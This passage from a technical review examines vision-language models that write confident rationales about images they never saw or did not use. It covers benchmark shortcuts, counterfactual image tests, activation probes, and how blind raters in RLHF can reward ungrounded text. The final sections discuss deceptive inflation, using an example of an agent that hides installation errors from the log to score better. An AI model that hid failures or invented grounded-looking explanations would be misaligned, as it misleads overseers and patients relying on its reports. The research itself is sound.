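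Accuracy was lower in guess mode than in mirage mode on all three benchmarks. Across the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro, mirage mode did better in 23, guess mode did better in five, and two were tied. The researchers infer that the model has two ways of operating: it reasons cautiously from the question when it treats the image as missing, and it also draws on hidden patterns when it treats the image as present.

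The drop in accuracy is better supported than this explanation. The experiment used one model and one wording. Besides revealing that the image was missing, the added sentence instructed the model to rely on its knowledge and write out a reason, and either instruction could have affected the answers. Still, a developer who trained the model on these questions by rewarding only correct answers would have rewarded it more often for answering as if it could see an image than for guessing openly.

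### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

The most widely repeated result concerns *ReXVQA*, a benchmark of chest X-ray questions by Pal and colleagues. Asadi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images, and trained it on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, this "super-guesser" beat every frontier model in the comparison and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have already seen the test questions.

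In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this as a sign that something is "deeply wrong". The benchmark is clearly flawed as a test of vision, but the result is much weaker evidence of how the model compares with radiologists. Asadi and colleagues describe no reader study of their own, so the human figure presumably comes from the three residents whom Pal and colleagues tested on 200 questions. Unlike the model, the residents had not studied 100,000 questions with the same answer key, and neither, as far as anyone has reported, had the frontier models. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and a model with that much practice can learn patterns in them, such as which findings tend to come up when they are absent.

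Models can do well on these questions even without such practice. Ahmed and colleagues gave 500 *ReXVQA* questions to five general-purpose VLMs, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The models averaged 61% without the X-ray and 74% with it. Guessing among the four options would score 25%.

The super-guesser's explanations matter more here than its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues write that they were comparable to the reference explanations and sometimes indistinguishable from them. They describe no similarity measure, blind comparison or human raters, so the claim is only their own impression. They also call the reference explanations human-written, although GPT-4o wrote those too. They do not specify in the methods section whether the training data included those explanations. If it did, it would not be surprising that one language model had learned to imitate another's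 style.

They also remark that the reasoning of frontier models shows no noticeable difference with and without images. The examples they print support this, but they did not measure it. Marasović and colleagues found that crowd workers approved most of GPT-2's rationales when they could not see the picture. That remains better evidence that people find such text convincing, even though GPT-2 was a far weaker model.

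### Filtering out the guessable questions

As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. Each model being compared first answers the whole benchmark without images. The filter then removes every question that any of them got right, and the models answer the remaining questions with images. An optional step trains a text-only model and also removes the questions it can answer, but the researchers skipped this.

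With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, the filter removed 77.0% of MicroVQA, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% of MMMU-Pro, and left 240, 514 and 428 questions. It's tempting to conclude that three-quarters of these questions don't need an image, but many were probably lucky guesses. The chance that at least one of three random guessers picks the right option out of five is

$$1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$$

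so the filter would remove about 49% of five-option questions even if the text contained no clues at all. For four-option questions the figure is 58%.

If a question's wording gave away its answer, several models should have answered it correctly. But on MicroVQA, the models mostly succeeded on different questions, as they would through luck or through clues that only one of them could use. If three models with these accuracies had succeeded independently of one another, they would have removed 79% of the questions, close to the actual 77%. Their successes overlapped more on the other two benchmarks, where independent successes would have removed 82% and 85%.

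Ahmed and colleagues made a similar criticism after applying the rule to their five VLMs and 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks. It flagged 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, but would have flagged 69.9% if the models had been five random guessers. The models did worse than guessers partly because they sometimes declined to answer or returned nothing. On MicroVQA, the rule flagged 74%, against 71% for guessers. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that such counts "say little". They give more weight to open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are much less likely. For 17.5% of those questions, at least one model answered correctly without the image.

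The scores on the filtered questions are also hard to interpret. With images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on all of MicroVQA but only 15.4% on the filtered version, which is below chance. The score fell because the filter keeps only questions that each model failed to answer correctly without the image, so a model that gives the same answer after seeing the image is wrong again. Like the re-sorted VQA-CP data of Agrawal and colleagues, the filtered benchmark makes the prior misleading, so a low score can't be taken as a measure of a model's true visual ability.

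Asadi and colleagues warn against treating these scores as absolute or comparing them with those of models that took no part in the filtering, but they consider changes in ranking important. The second and third models swapped places on two of the three benchmarks. After filtering, the gap between them was about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM. Gemini-3-Pro stayed first throughout.

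### Twenty-three benchmarks compared with chance

In *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026) measure the floor directly. They tested 23 multiple-choice visual benchmarks under four conditions: with the correct image and question, with the image swapped for a random one, with the question swapped, and with both swapped. The last condition shows how well a model does when neither input helps. They swapped images instead of blanking them because a blank image is unlike anything in normal use and can make a model behave unpredictably. Their main results come from a majority vote of three open models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters.

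With the correct question and the wrong image, the models beat the random baseline by 35 percentage points on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, by 26 on GQA and by 11 on MMMU. Models also often did well with the correct image and the wrong question. On MMBench, they beat the baseline by 41 points this way, because the answer options remained in place and the picture often matched only one of them. Only four of the 23 benchmarks seemed to require both inputs, and even these included some questions that did not. On one of the four, built from COCO photographs, models with the wrong image answered 54% of questions about relative location correctly, against a random baseline of 32%.

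On the same benchmark's counting questions, models given the wrong image scored 4%, far below the 22% baseline, presumably because they counted the objects in the picture they had. This shows that the models were using the image, but it also means that a swapped image gives them false evidence, so the score can understate how much the text reveals. Larger models were no less prone to shortcuts, and on AI2D accuracy with the wrong image rose from 56% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. Madaan and colleagues scored only the chosen options, so their results don't cover explanations.

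### Newer models

In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 VLMs, some newer than those in the original work. They asked each question with its own image, with a wrong image from the same field, with one from another field, and with a black image. They report mirages as a share of all four cases, which caps the rate at 75%. As a share of the three cases where the model should have objected, the rates are 76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 92% for Kimi-K3 and 97% for GPT-5.4.

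These rates are probably too high. Two of the three cases use wrong images, and the judge read only the response. Ahmed and colleagues found that this set-up overcounts. In their test of the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate across blank and wrong images was 74% according to a judge of this kind and 39% according to human annotators.

Miah and colleagues also asked the models to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank before answering. Claude Opus 4.8 then accepted only 15% of the unsuitable images as related, Kimi-K3 16% and GPT-5.4 24%. These models can usually identify an unsuitable image when prompted to check, so most of their mirages under the ordinary prompt are not failures of perception. Weaker models improved much less, and BLIP2-OPT-2.7B still accepted every image.

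Vision-language models can also answer questions about images too degraded to use. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) degraded medical images in steps and recorded whether MedGemma, a medical VLM, kept answering after the images became unusable. On one set of images, it still answered 65% of the questions with noise but only 16% with blur. On another set, HAM10000, it almost never declined to answer.

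Accuracy without images varies far more between benchmarks. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that six open models scored between 1% and 9% without images on a benchmark that controls for how questions are phrased. On *CueClash* (2026), which asks about spatial relations, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 50.3% from the text alone. With the image, Opus 5.5 scored between 86% and 92%, depending on what else it received. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that, within a single benchmark, removing the images lowered accuracy by up to 60 points on some tasks and by almost nothing on others. On one task with a fixed layout, Gemma4-31B scored 100% without them. The models were often repeating an answer that was common in the data.

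How often models report that an image is missing also varies by benchmark. The five VLMs tested by Ahmed and colleagues did so in about half of their replies to TextVQA, which asks what is written in a scene, but almost never on MicroVQA. This is partly because MicroVQA offers a list of options and TextVQA mostly does not. The models were least likely to report a missing image on a benchmark where they scored almost as well from the text alone (57%) as with the image (60%).

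The problems with the mirage score and B-Clean don't undermine the claim that models can write rationales that look grounded without having the evidence, which is the first step in the argument that ungrounded text leads to ungrounded training. The Phantom-0 questions had no image attached, so every visual detail in the answers came from somewhere else, yet the details were specific and stated without hedging. It is much harder to tell how often models write such rationales without using an image they were given, because the response doesn't show whether they used it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for signs of this in the model's internal activity instead.

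## Tests of whether an explanation depends on the evidence

A model that can describe an X-ray it was never given may still use an X-ray when it has one. Testing whether it does requires running the same question at least twice with different evidence. A rater who compares finished responses to a single image can't see whether either response would change if the evidence did.

Such tests can support three findings, which people often treat as one even though each can hold without the other two. First, the model's answer may depend on the evidence, so that a different X-ray, for example, would have led to a different diagnosis. Second, the rationale may depend on the evidence, so that a different X-ray would have led to a different description. Third, the rationale may be true of the evidence, which someone can check by looking at the X-ray, without rerunning the model.

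### One X-ray, five interventions

Researchers change the evidence in five main ways. They remove it, swap it for evidence from another item, mask the region that decides the answer, mask an irrelevant region for comparison, or edit one fact so that the right answer changes. The table applies all five to an invented case in which a model is given the X-ray of the 79-year-old with heart failure and answers the question "Is there fluid around the lungs?" Its rationale describes the angles between the diaphragm and the ribs, which fluid makes blunt.

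| Image the model receives | Probability of "yes" | Drop (points) | Angles, according to the rationale | True of the image? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with fluid | 92% | – | Blunted | Yes |
| None | 78% | 14 | Blunted | No image |
| Another patient's, with fluid | 90% | 2 | Blunted | Yes |
| Another patient's, without fluid | 35% | 57 | Sharp | Yes |
| Original, both angles masked | 74% | 18 | Blunted | Hidden |
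| Original, equal areas masked elsewhere | 87% | 5 | Blunted | Yes |
| Original, fluid edited out | 60% | 32 | Blunted | No |

Removing the X-ray makes little difference, because heart failure alone makes fluid likely. This test alone could suggest that the model ignores the X-ray, but the swaps show that it uses it. Swapping in the X-ray of a patient without fluid lowers the probability by 57 points, while swapping in one from another patient with fluid lowers it by only 2. But the patient without fluid also has a normal-sized heart. Removing only the fluid lowers the probability by 32 points, so much of the larger drop probably came from the heart and other differences between the patients. Masking the angles lowers it by 18 points, of which about 5 may be a reaction to black rectangles in general.

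The model still answers "yes" for the edited X-ray, now incorrectly, and its rationale still describes blunted angles. So the answer depends partly on the fluid. The description of the angles was true of the original X-ray, but it does not depend on the fluid, because it changed only when the whole X-ray did.

### Removing and swapping the image

Researchers who remove the image usually measure how far accuracy falls, as the mirage score does. A model may have used the image even if accuracy doesn't fall, and the size of any drop depends on how the model responds to an input it rarely encounters. Lotfinia and colleagues showed this by replacing every chest X-ray with the same block of random noise, and then with the same photograph of a cat. The three multimodal systems that normally used the image answered No to every question about a finding, when they answered at all. They kept their correct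 No answers and lost every correct Yes, so their accuracy reflected only how many findings were absent.

Swaps avoid this problem because the model still receives an ordinary X-ray. Lotfinia and colleagues combine their same-label and opposite-label swaps into a single measure, calculated over the answers that were originally correct:

$$P(\text{change} \mid \text{opposite label}) - P(\text{change} \mid \text{same label})$$

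For the medical model MedGemma-1.5-4B, this difference was 53.5% − 23.9% = 29.6 points. A system that always gives the same answer scores zero, however often that answer is correct on the test set. A result near zero therefore means the answers do not depend on the finding, although they may still vary with the image, as Mistral's did.

Any other difference between the two patients is a confound. Lotfinia and colleagues matched the replacements only on the finding in question, so an answer could instead depend on a pacemaker or the angle of the X-ray beam. When they kept only swaps between films taken from the same direction, the difference for the four systems that used the image fell from 23–42 points to 16–34.

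Using the image also improved accuracy less than one might expect. On the 1,976 questions that require the X-ray, the best multimodal system, Gemma-4-26B, had a balanced accuracy of 63.4%, about ten points above a text-only model. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on questions whose answer is Yes and its accuracy on those whose answer is No, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

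### Masking part of the image

Lotfinia and colleagues had radiologist-drawn boxes around the finding for 452 of their questions. They blacked out the box and counted how many correct answers changed. As a control, they blacked out an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. The image-only classifier in the table receives no question text and has a separate output for each finding.

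| System | Answers changed, marked region hidden (%) | Answers changed, other region hidden (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 15.3 | 18.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 9.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 13.5 | 4.0 |
| Image-only classifier | 6.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

(For Gemma, the difference covers only the cases it answered under every condition.)

The control matters most for Qwen3-VL-32B. Covering the marked region changed 17.5% of its correct answers, but most of those changes could be a reaction to any black rectangle. Moving the control rectangle to a far corner of the film raises MedGemma's difference from 18.2 to 27.9 points, but this comparison is lenient because a corner contains little anatomy. The mirrored position is stricter, and may be too strict when a finding affects both lungs, because the control then hides evidence as well.

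If hiding the decisive region doesn't change a model's answer, the model may have ignored the image, or it may have used other parts of it. For example, the image-only classifier, which has no question to guess from, changed 59.5% of its correct answers after an opposite-label swap but only 6.3% after the marked region was hidden.

Radiologists also often reach the same answer when the marked region is hidden. Two of them read 100 of these X-rays with and without the masks, and were told to use the rest of the image if a rectangle covered what they needed. Hiding the marked region changed 38.4% of one reader's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's. This was partly because the boxes did not always cover all of the finding. When two radiologists reviewed a sample of 120 boxes, one judged that 58 covered the finding's main location and the other judged that 47 did. In 176 of the 452 cases,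 the finding also had more than one box, and the mask covered only one of them.

A fair test therefore has to account for the evidence that remains. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses an image editor to alter the visual features that a model's explanation cites. Under its scoring instructions, the model's answer should change if the edit removed the main cause, but may stay the same if other valid evidence is still visible.

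A model's confidence can't replace these tests. Qwen3-VL-32B was on average 82% confident in the correct answers that changed when the marked region was hidden, and 94% confident in those that did not. The other systems showed the same pattern. This may only be because borderline answers change more easily, but high confidence is still no sign that the model relied on the marked region.

### Editing one fact

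The most direct test is to edit an image so that the right answer changes, because a model that gives the same answer for both versions must be wrong about at least one. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 687 pairs of original and edited images. In one kind of edit, the weight printed on an object changes from 8 kg to 4 kg while the question stays the same. The paper reports how often a model answers correctly for both images. It also reports a *collapse rate*, which is how often the model gives the same answer for both images, among pairs where it got at least one right.

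GPT-4o, from 2024, solved both images in 23.3% of pairs and had a collapse rate of 50.6%. GPT-5.5, from 2026, solved both in 78.6% of pairs and had a collapse rate of 5.8%, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved both in 57.2% and had a collapse rate of 13.1%. Newer models respond much more reliably to changes in the image. Kimi K2.6's answers depended on the images but were often wrong. It had the lowest collapse rate of the 24 models, 2.9%, but solved both images in only 41.6% of pairs.

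These figures come from tests that showed the two images in separate calls. When the edited image followed the original in the same conversation, some models did much worse. Qwen3.6-Plus solved only 49.3% of pairs, down from 80.2%, and often repeated its earlier answer. A person who asks a follow-up question about a second scan may run into a similar problem.

A repeated answer can also mean that the model processed the image but failed to detect the change. Zhu and colleagues found fewer collapses when the edits were easier to see, which suggests that such failures explain some of the collapses. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using classic optical illusions. Models often gave the textbook answer to the original illusion and repeated it after the researchers inverted the illusion, although people could easily see the difference. Memory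 appeared to override the image in GPT-5, while the Qwen models seemed limited by how well they processed it.

Editing can leave artefacts, and a model might react to those instead of the edited fact. Zhu and colleagues avoided this in 515 of their pairs by drawing both images from a template. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used photographs and had an image editor remove one object from each. As a control, the same editor reproduced the photograph without removing anything. Removing an object shifted the models' answer probabilities more than reproduction alone did.

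### Rationales that cite the image while the answer ignores it

Lotfinia et al. and Zhu et al. scored only answers. The object-removal study also tests whether rationales mention the removed object. If removing a backpack changes the answer, a faithful rationale should mention the backpack. Across eight open models, the rationales did not do this reliably. They could omit an object whose removal greatly shifted the answer and mention one whose removal had little effect.

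The simplest way to score this test counts a failure only when the top answer changes and the rationale doesn't mention the object. This is misleading because a model that ignored every image would never change its answer and would score 100%. The researchers therefore prefer to measure the correlation between the size of the probability shift and whether the rationale mentions the object.

*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) started instead with rationales that seemed to rely on the image. Its benchmark contains 21,977 everyday actions, each set in one of 8,444 images. People rated how morally acceptable each action was, from 1 to 5, and recorded whether they had based their rating on the text, the image or both. For example, accepting an opened bottle of water from an older stranger sounds risky, but it seems less so when the image shows an overheated person and a concerned adult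 in a public place in daylight.

Models rated the same actions and explained their ratings. A second model, GPT-4o, judged which evidence each rationale treated as necessary, not counting evidence from the image that the rationale merely described. When GPT-4o judged that a rationale relied on the image, the researchers replaced the image with a grey patch and had the first model rate the action again. The rating moved by at least one point in only 31% to 44% of these cases, depending on the model. When the rationale seemed to rely on the text, removing the text moved 49% to 66% of ratings.

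The comparison between image and text is uneven because replacing the text removes the action the model is supposed to rate, whereas replacing the image removes only the setting. The rating scale is also coarse. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned first, 83% of its ratings fell in two of the five categories, so a grey patch could have changed its assessment without moving the rating by a full point. The verifier is not fully reliable either. People agreed with its labels on 71.5% of 200 rationales, though most disagreements were about whether a rationale relied on the image alone or on both sources. These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but the low rate for image-based rationales is still hard to reconcile with the claims in those rationales.

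When people thought the image mattered, between 54% and 79% of the models' rationales also rested on the text alone or on nothing specific. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate, though it almost never based a rating on invented visual details (0.1%). A rationale can thus avoid false claims about an image without giving the image any role in the decision. A rater who rewarded explanations for discussing the picture would reward many of this kind, although Park and colleagues did not test what raters prefer.

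### Answer first or rationale first

Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, tested how much it matters whether a model writes its rationale before or after its answer. They gave two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, the same instructions in both conditions and reversed only the order of the rationale and the answer.

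On easy questions that combined a photograph with general knowledge, Qwen gave the same answer 91.5% of the time whether it wrote its rationale before or after the answer. The order mattered much more when Qwen had to recognise that an image contradicted a sentence. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 79.2% with the rationale first and 52.1% with the answer first, and the two answers agreed only 58.1% of the time. After further training on explanations in both orders, the F1 scores were 87.4% with the rationale first and 88.4% with the answer first, and agreement rose to 93.5%.

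Liang and colleagues treat agreement between answers given before and after the rationale as a sign of faithfulness. They reason that if a rationale reflects how the model reaches its answer, its position should hardly matter. The opposite reading is at least as plausible, because an answer that changes when the rationale comes first has been influenced by the rationale, while one that never changes may have nothing to do with it. For example, on one task that required choosing between two images, LLaVA's answers agreed 98.7% of the time because it nearly always chose the first image, and it was right 0.8% of the time. Some disagreement may also be due to formatting, since the researchers' software had more trouble reading rationale-first output.

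A model can answer correctly and still give a rationale that doesn't match its answer. After training, LLaVA correctly answered that some orange airport vehicles were for air traffic, but then explained that they carried passengers.

Liang and colleagues never changed an image, so their experiment tests the link between rationale and answer, not whether either depends on the evidence. The object-removal study did change the images, and found that explanations written after the answer matched shifts in the answer's probability better than explanations written before it. One possible reason is that the wording of a rationale written first may differ between two images for reasons unrelated to the missing object, and the answer then shifts with the wording.

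### Signs inside the model

*Mirage Probes* uses a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, to look for ungrounded answers. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property of the model's behaviour from these numbers. The researchers trained probes on two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct, to detect mirage-like responses to images the models did receive.

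The researchers used a removal test to label the training data for the probes. If the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, they labelled its response mirage-like. If it objected to the missing image, they labelled its response to the real image non-mirage-like. They left out the cases in between. These labels have the usual weakness of removal tests, because a model that examined an X-ray carefully and found exactly what it would have guessed without the image would count as mirage-like.

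The researchers paired rewordings of one question about the same image that had led to opposite labels, to keep the probes from just learning topics or phrases. Linear probes trained on these pairs were right 57% to 75% of the time across three benchmarks, where chance was about 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the response was right 45% to 67% of the time. The probes did better in every comparison, by 1 to 13 points, so the activations seem to contain some extra information, though not always much.

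Other probes used the difference between a model's activations with and without the image, and reached 71% to 97%. These figures are less impressive than they look because the labels depend on how similar the two responses are, and the activations include the model's processing of its response. A probe could therefore score well by detecting that one response describes a scan and the other asks for one.

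The researchers also suggest that there are two kinds of mirage: the model either answers from patterns in the text without using visual information, or internally forms something like a false image and answers from that. Removing guessable questions from the training data might reduce the first kind but not the second. The evidence for the distinction is indirect. Probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions where the text gives little help, and worse on benchmarks where it gives more. The researchers call the distinction a hypothesis and describe their main result as correlational, because they did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed.

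### Is an accurate explanation enough?

One might object that if an explanation is accurate, it doesn't matter whether it used the evidence. A patient with fluid around the lungs benefits from being told, whether the model used the X-ray or guessed. Doctors also rely on a patient's history and on which conditions are common, and people don't think less of a true statement because it was easy to predict.

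The objection holds for a statement that someone has already checked against the evidence. It is much weaker for a model that someone trusts because it has usually been accurate. Suppose that 90% of patients like this one have fluid. One model always reports fluid and is right 90% of the time. Another examines the X-ray, and is right for 90% of patients with fluid and 90% of those without. Their accuracy is identical. But a doctor who reads the first model's report learns nothing, since the chance of fluid was 90% before and is 90% afterwards. A report of fluid from the second model raises the chance to

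$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9}{0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1} \approx 99\%$$

and a report of no fluid lowers it to 50%, which is a good reason to look again. For the patients without fluid, the first model is always wrong, and its rationale describes blunted angles that are not there.

The chest X-ray audit contains real cases of this. LLaVA-Med-7B, which answers Yes to everything, scored 100% on a set of 80 X-rays in which the finding was always present. Three radiologists scored 59%, 74% and 81%. On a set of 200 where the finding was present in half the cases, always answering Yes would score 50%, and the two radiologists who read the set scored 82% and 86%. The text-only model that did well when every finding was present would have misinformed more than nine in ten patients who did not have the finding.

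People most need an explanation when a patient is unusual, because they could have guessed the answer in a typical case themselves. For an unusual patient, a rationale based on the prior is likely to be both wrong and convincing. Accuracy can still be a sufficient test if the evaluation includes enough unusual cases, or pairs of cases that differ only in the decisive fact, because a model can't do well on those from the prior alone.

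## What a rater who cannot see the evidence teaches a model

The raters whose grades are used in training usually can't run swap tests, and some never see the X-ray. We can work out part of what their grades can teach a model using algebra alone.

### A reward that depends only on the text

Let $q$ be the question, $e$ the evidence and $t$ the text that the model writes. A blind rater's grade can depend on $q$ and $t$ but not on $e$, so a reward model fitted to such grades gives a score $r(q,t)$. If the trained model writes $t$ with probability $\pi(t \mid q,e)$, its expected reward is

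$$\sum_t \pi(t \mid q,e)\, r(q,t)$$

The expected score is highest when the model always writes the highest-scoring text. Since the X-ray $e$ does not affect the score, that text is the same for every X-ray. A model optimised without limit would therefore describe the lungs of every 79-year-old with heart failure in the same words, whatever the X-ray showed. If several texts tied for the highest score, the model could still use the X-ray to choose among them, but doing so would not raise its score.

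Developers usually stop short of this limit by penalising the model for straying from a *reference model*, typically the one they started with. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best policy, meaning the best rule for choosing what to write, is then

$$\pi^*(t \mid q,e) = \frac{1}{Z(q,e)}\,\text{ref}(t \mid q,e)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(q,t)}{\beta}\right)$$

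where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the starting belief and the exponential term as the new information. A blind rater supplies the same new information for every X-ray. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula for human preferences and for verifiable rewards, which differ only in where $r$ comes from. That difference is important here, because an answer key based on the X-ray makes the reward depend on $e$ even if the program that applies the key never processes the image.

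Dividing the formula for one text by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(t_1 \mid q,e)}{\pi^*(t_2 \mid q,e)} = \frac{\text{ref}(t_1 \mid q,e)}{\text{ref}(t_2 \mid q,e)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(q,t_1)-r(q,t_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

The last factor is the same for every X-ray, so if the odds of writing "blunted" instead of "sharp" differ between two patients, that difference comes from the reference model, not the reward.

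But it can make the existing grounding matter less. Suppose the reference model writes "blunted" for 90% of patients with fluid and 20% of those without, and "sharp" for the rest. Blind raters score "blunted" one point higher because it fits heart failure, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds of "blunted" then rise by a factor of about 7.4 in both groups, which raises the rates to 98.5% and 65% and shrinks the gap between them from 70 points to 34. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.2$, the gap would be less than 3 points.

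The formula gives the best policy for each question separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all questions, so training on one kind of question can change how it uses images in another, and only experiments can show how. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn that "an image in the prompt is not an image in the learning signal". They found that some models improved at questions about images after training without images.

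### How good the behaviour looks to the rater

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a more general theory, in which the rater may see some of what happened and has beliefs about the rest. Let $s$ be everything that happened and $O(s)$ the part the rater observes. The *return* $G(s)$ is how much the rater would value $s$ if they knew all of it. Instead, the rater has a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, a probability for each possible course of events $s'$ given the observation. The return as it looks to the rater is the average under that belief:

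$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

The rater compares pairs of observations, and the theory models the rater's choices by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to these apparent returns. Standard RLHF treats the choices as if the rater had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant and trains the model to maximise the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, called $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the average true return, $J$. Lang and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation, which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

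The rater can be wrong in two directions. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true one, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short, or zero. Averaged over everything a policy $\pi$ might do, these errors account for the whole gap between appearance and reality:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \overline{E}^{+}(\pi) - \overline{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

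A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to another, if it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the rater. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error but is actually worse, so it has sacrificed too much to correct the rater's low opinion. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who spends a whole meeting explaining last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

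Their main theorem compares the policy that RLHF selects with a truly optimal one. If the selected policy is worse but looks better to the rater, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The selected policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the optimal one, so its $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. By the equation above, it must then have more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

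The theorem also assumes that what happened determines what the rater observes, that raters choose according to the formula, and that training finds the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. It does not show that RLHF will select a bad policy, because the behaviour that looks best to the rater may also be the best, even if the rater has false beliefs about it.

### A hidden error message

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a software agent that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The rater sees only a log. The agent can run the CUDA installation normally, which logs success or failure, or with an option that discards error messages. If the log shows only that the drivers installed, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure.

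Installing the drivers is worth 1 point and installing CUDA another 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses 1 more. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and a rater who sees the ambiguous log thinks the agent is equally likely to have hidden a failure or to have stopped after installing the drivers. The rater then values the log at −2, the average of −5 for a hidden failure and 1 for stopping. An openly reported failure is worth −4, so hiding the error raises the rater's score by 2 points while lowering the true score by 1.

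The table shows the average return of each policy for this case and two others. In each cell, the true return comes first and the apparent return second.

| Chance of success | Suspicion of a hidden failure | Stop after drivers | Install, log errors | Install, hide errors | RLHF selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 / −2.0 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 3.0 / 4.5 | Hide errors |
| 50% | 90% | 1.0 / −4.4 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 3.0 / 3.3 | Log errors |
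| 10% | 90% | 1.0 / −4.4 | −2.5 / −2.5 | −3.4 / −2.9 | Log errors |

In the first row, hiding errors looks 1 point better to the rater than logging them but is actually 0.5 points worse, which is deceptive inflation. The rater would have to be more than 83% suspicious to prevent it. In the second row, the rater is suspicious enough, and training selects the best policy.

But the same suspicion does harm in the third row, where the installation will probably fail and the agent should stop after the drivers. Stopping produces the ambiguous log, which the suspicious rater marks down to −4.4. The agent therefore attempts an installation with a 10% chance of success. This overjustification happens because the rater prefers an openly reported failure to an ambiguous log. So no single level of suspicion is right for every case, and telling a rater to "be more sceptical" may only replace one problem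 with the other.

Changing how raters choose doesn't always help either. Lang and colleagues describe an agent with three possible actions. The best action usually looks identical to the second one to the rater, but sometimes leads to the outcome of the third, which the rater can recognise. Training never selects the best action, whichever observation the rater prefers. If the rater prefers the appearance shared by the first two actions, training selects the second, which always produces it. Otherwise, training selects the third. In the same way, a model that examines every X-ray and occasionally has to report that a film is unreadable could lose to one that always writes a tidy description.

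However, *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that an assistant that shares a person's goals may still have reason to suppress information, for example if the person makes more mistakes when given all of it. A short rationale that leaves out minor findings could serve its reader well, so omission alone isn't a sign of deceptive inflation.

### Installation logs and X-ray explanations

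Lang and colleagues leave out systems that directly tell people what happened, as a rationale does. Their mathematics still applies if we count the text as part of what happened. The full situation is then the question, the X-ray and the text, and a blind rater sees all of it except the X-ray. The apparent return therefore depends only on the question and the text, so it is an $r(q,t)$ of the kind in the derivation above.

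Background knowledge doesn't remove the problem. In an invented example, 90% of patients like this one have fluid, and a grounded model is right for 95% of those with fluid and 95% of those without. A blind rater knows both figures and scores each report by the probability that it is true, so a report of fluid scores 99.4% and a report of no fluid scores 67.9%. The grounded model's average score is 95%, the same as its accuracy.

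Training on these scores teaches the model to report fluid every time. Each report then scores 99.4%, but only 90% are true. The rater was right about medicine and about the original model, but the scores became wrong because the rater didn't update those beliefs about the model as training changed it.

If the rater knew that the new model always reports fluid, each report would score 90% and the grounded model would win. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that, for a rater who knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly, the apparent and true average returns are equal. They call this assumption unrealistic, but the result suggests that blind ratings should be less misleading when developers collect new ones as the model changes and tell raters what it tends to report. A reward model trained once on old choices can't adjust in this way.

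### When modelling the rater's ignorance helps

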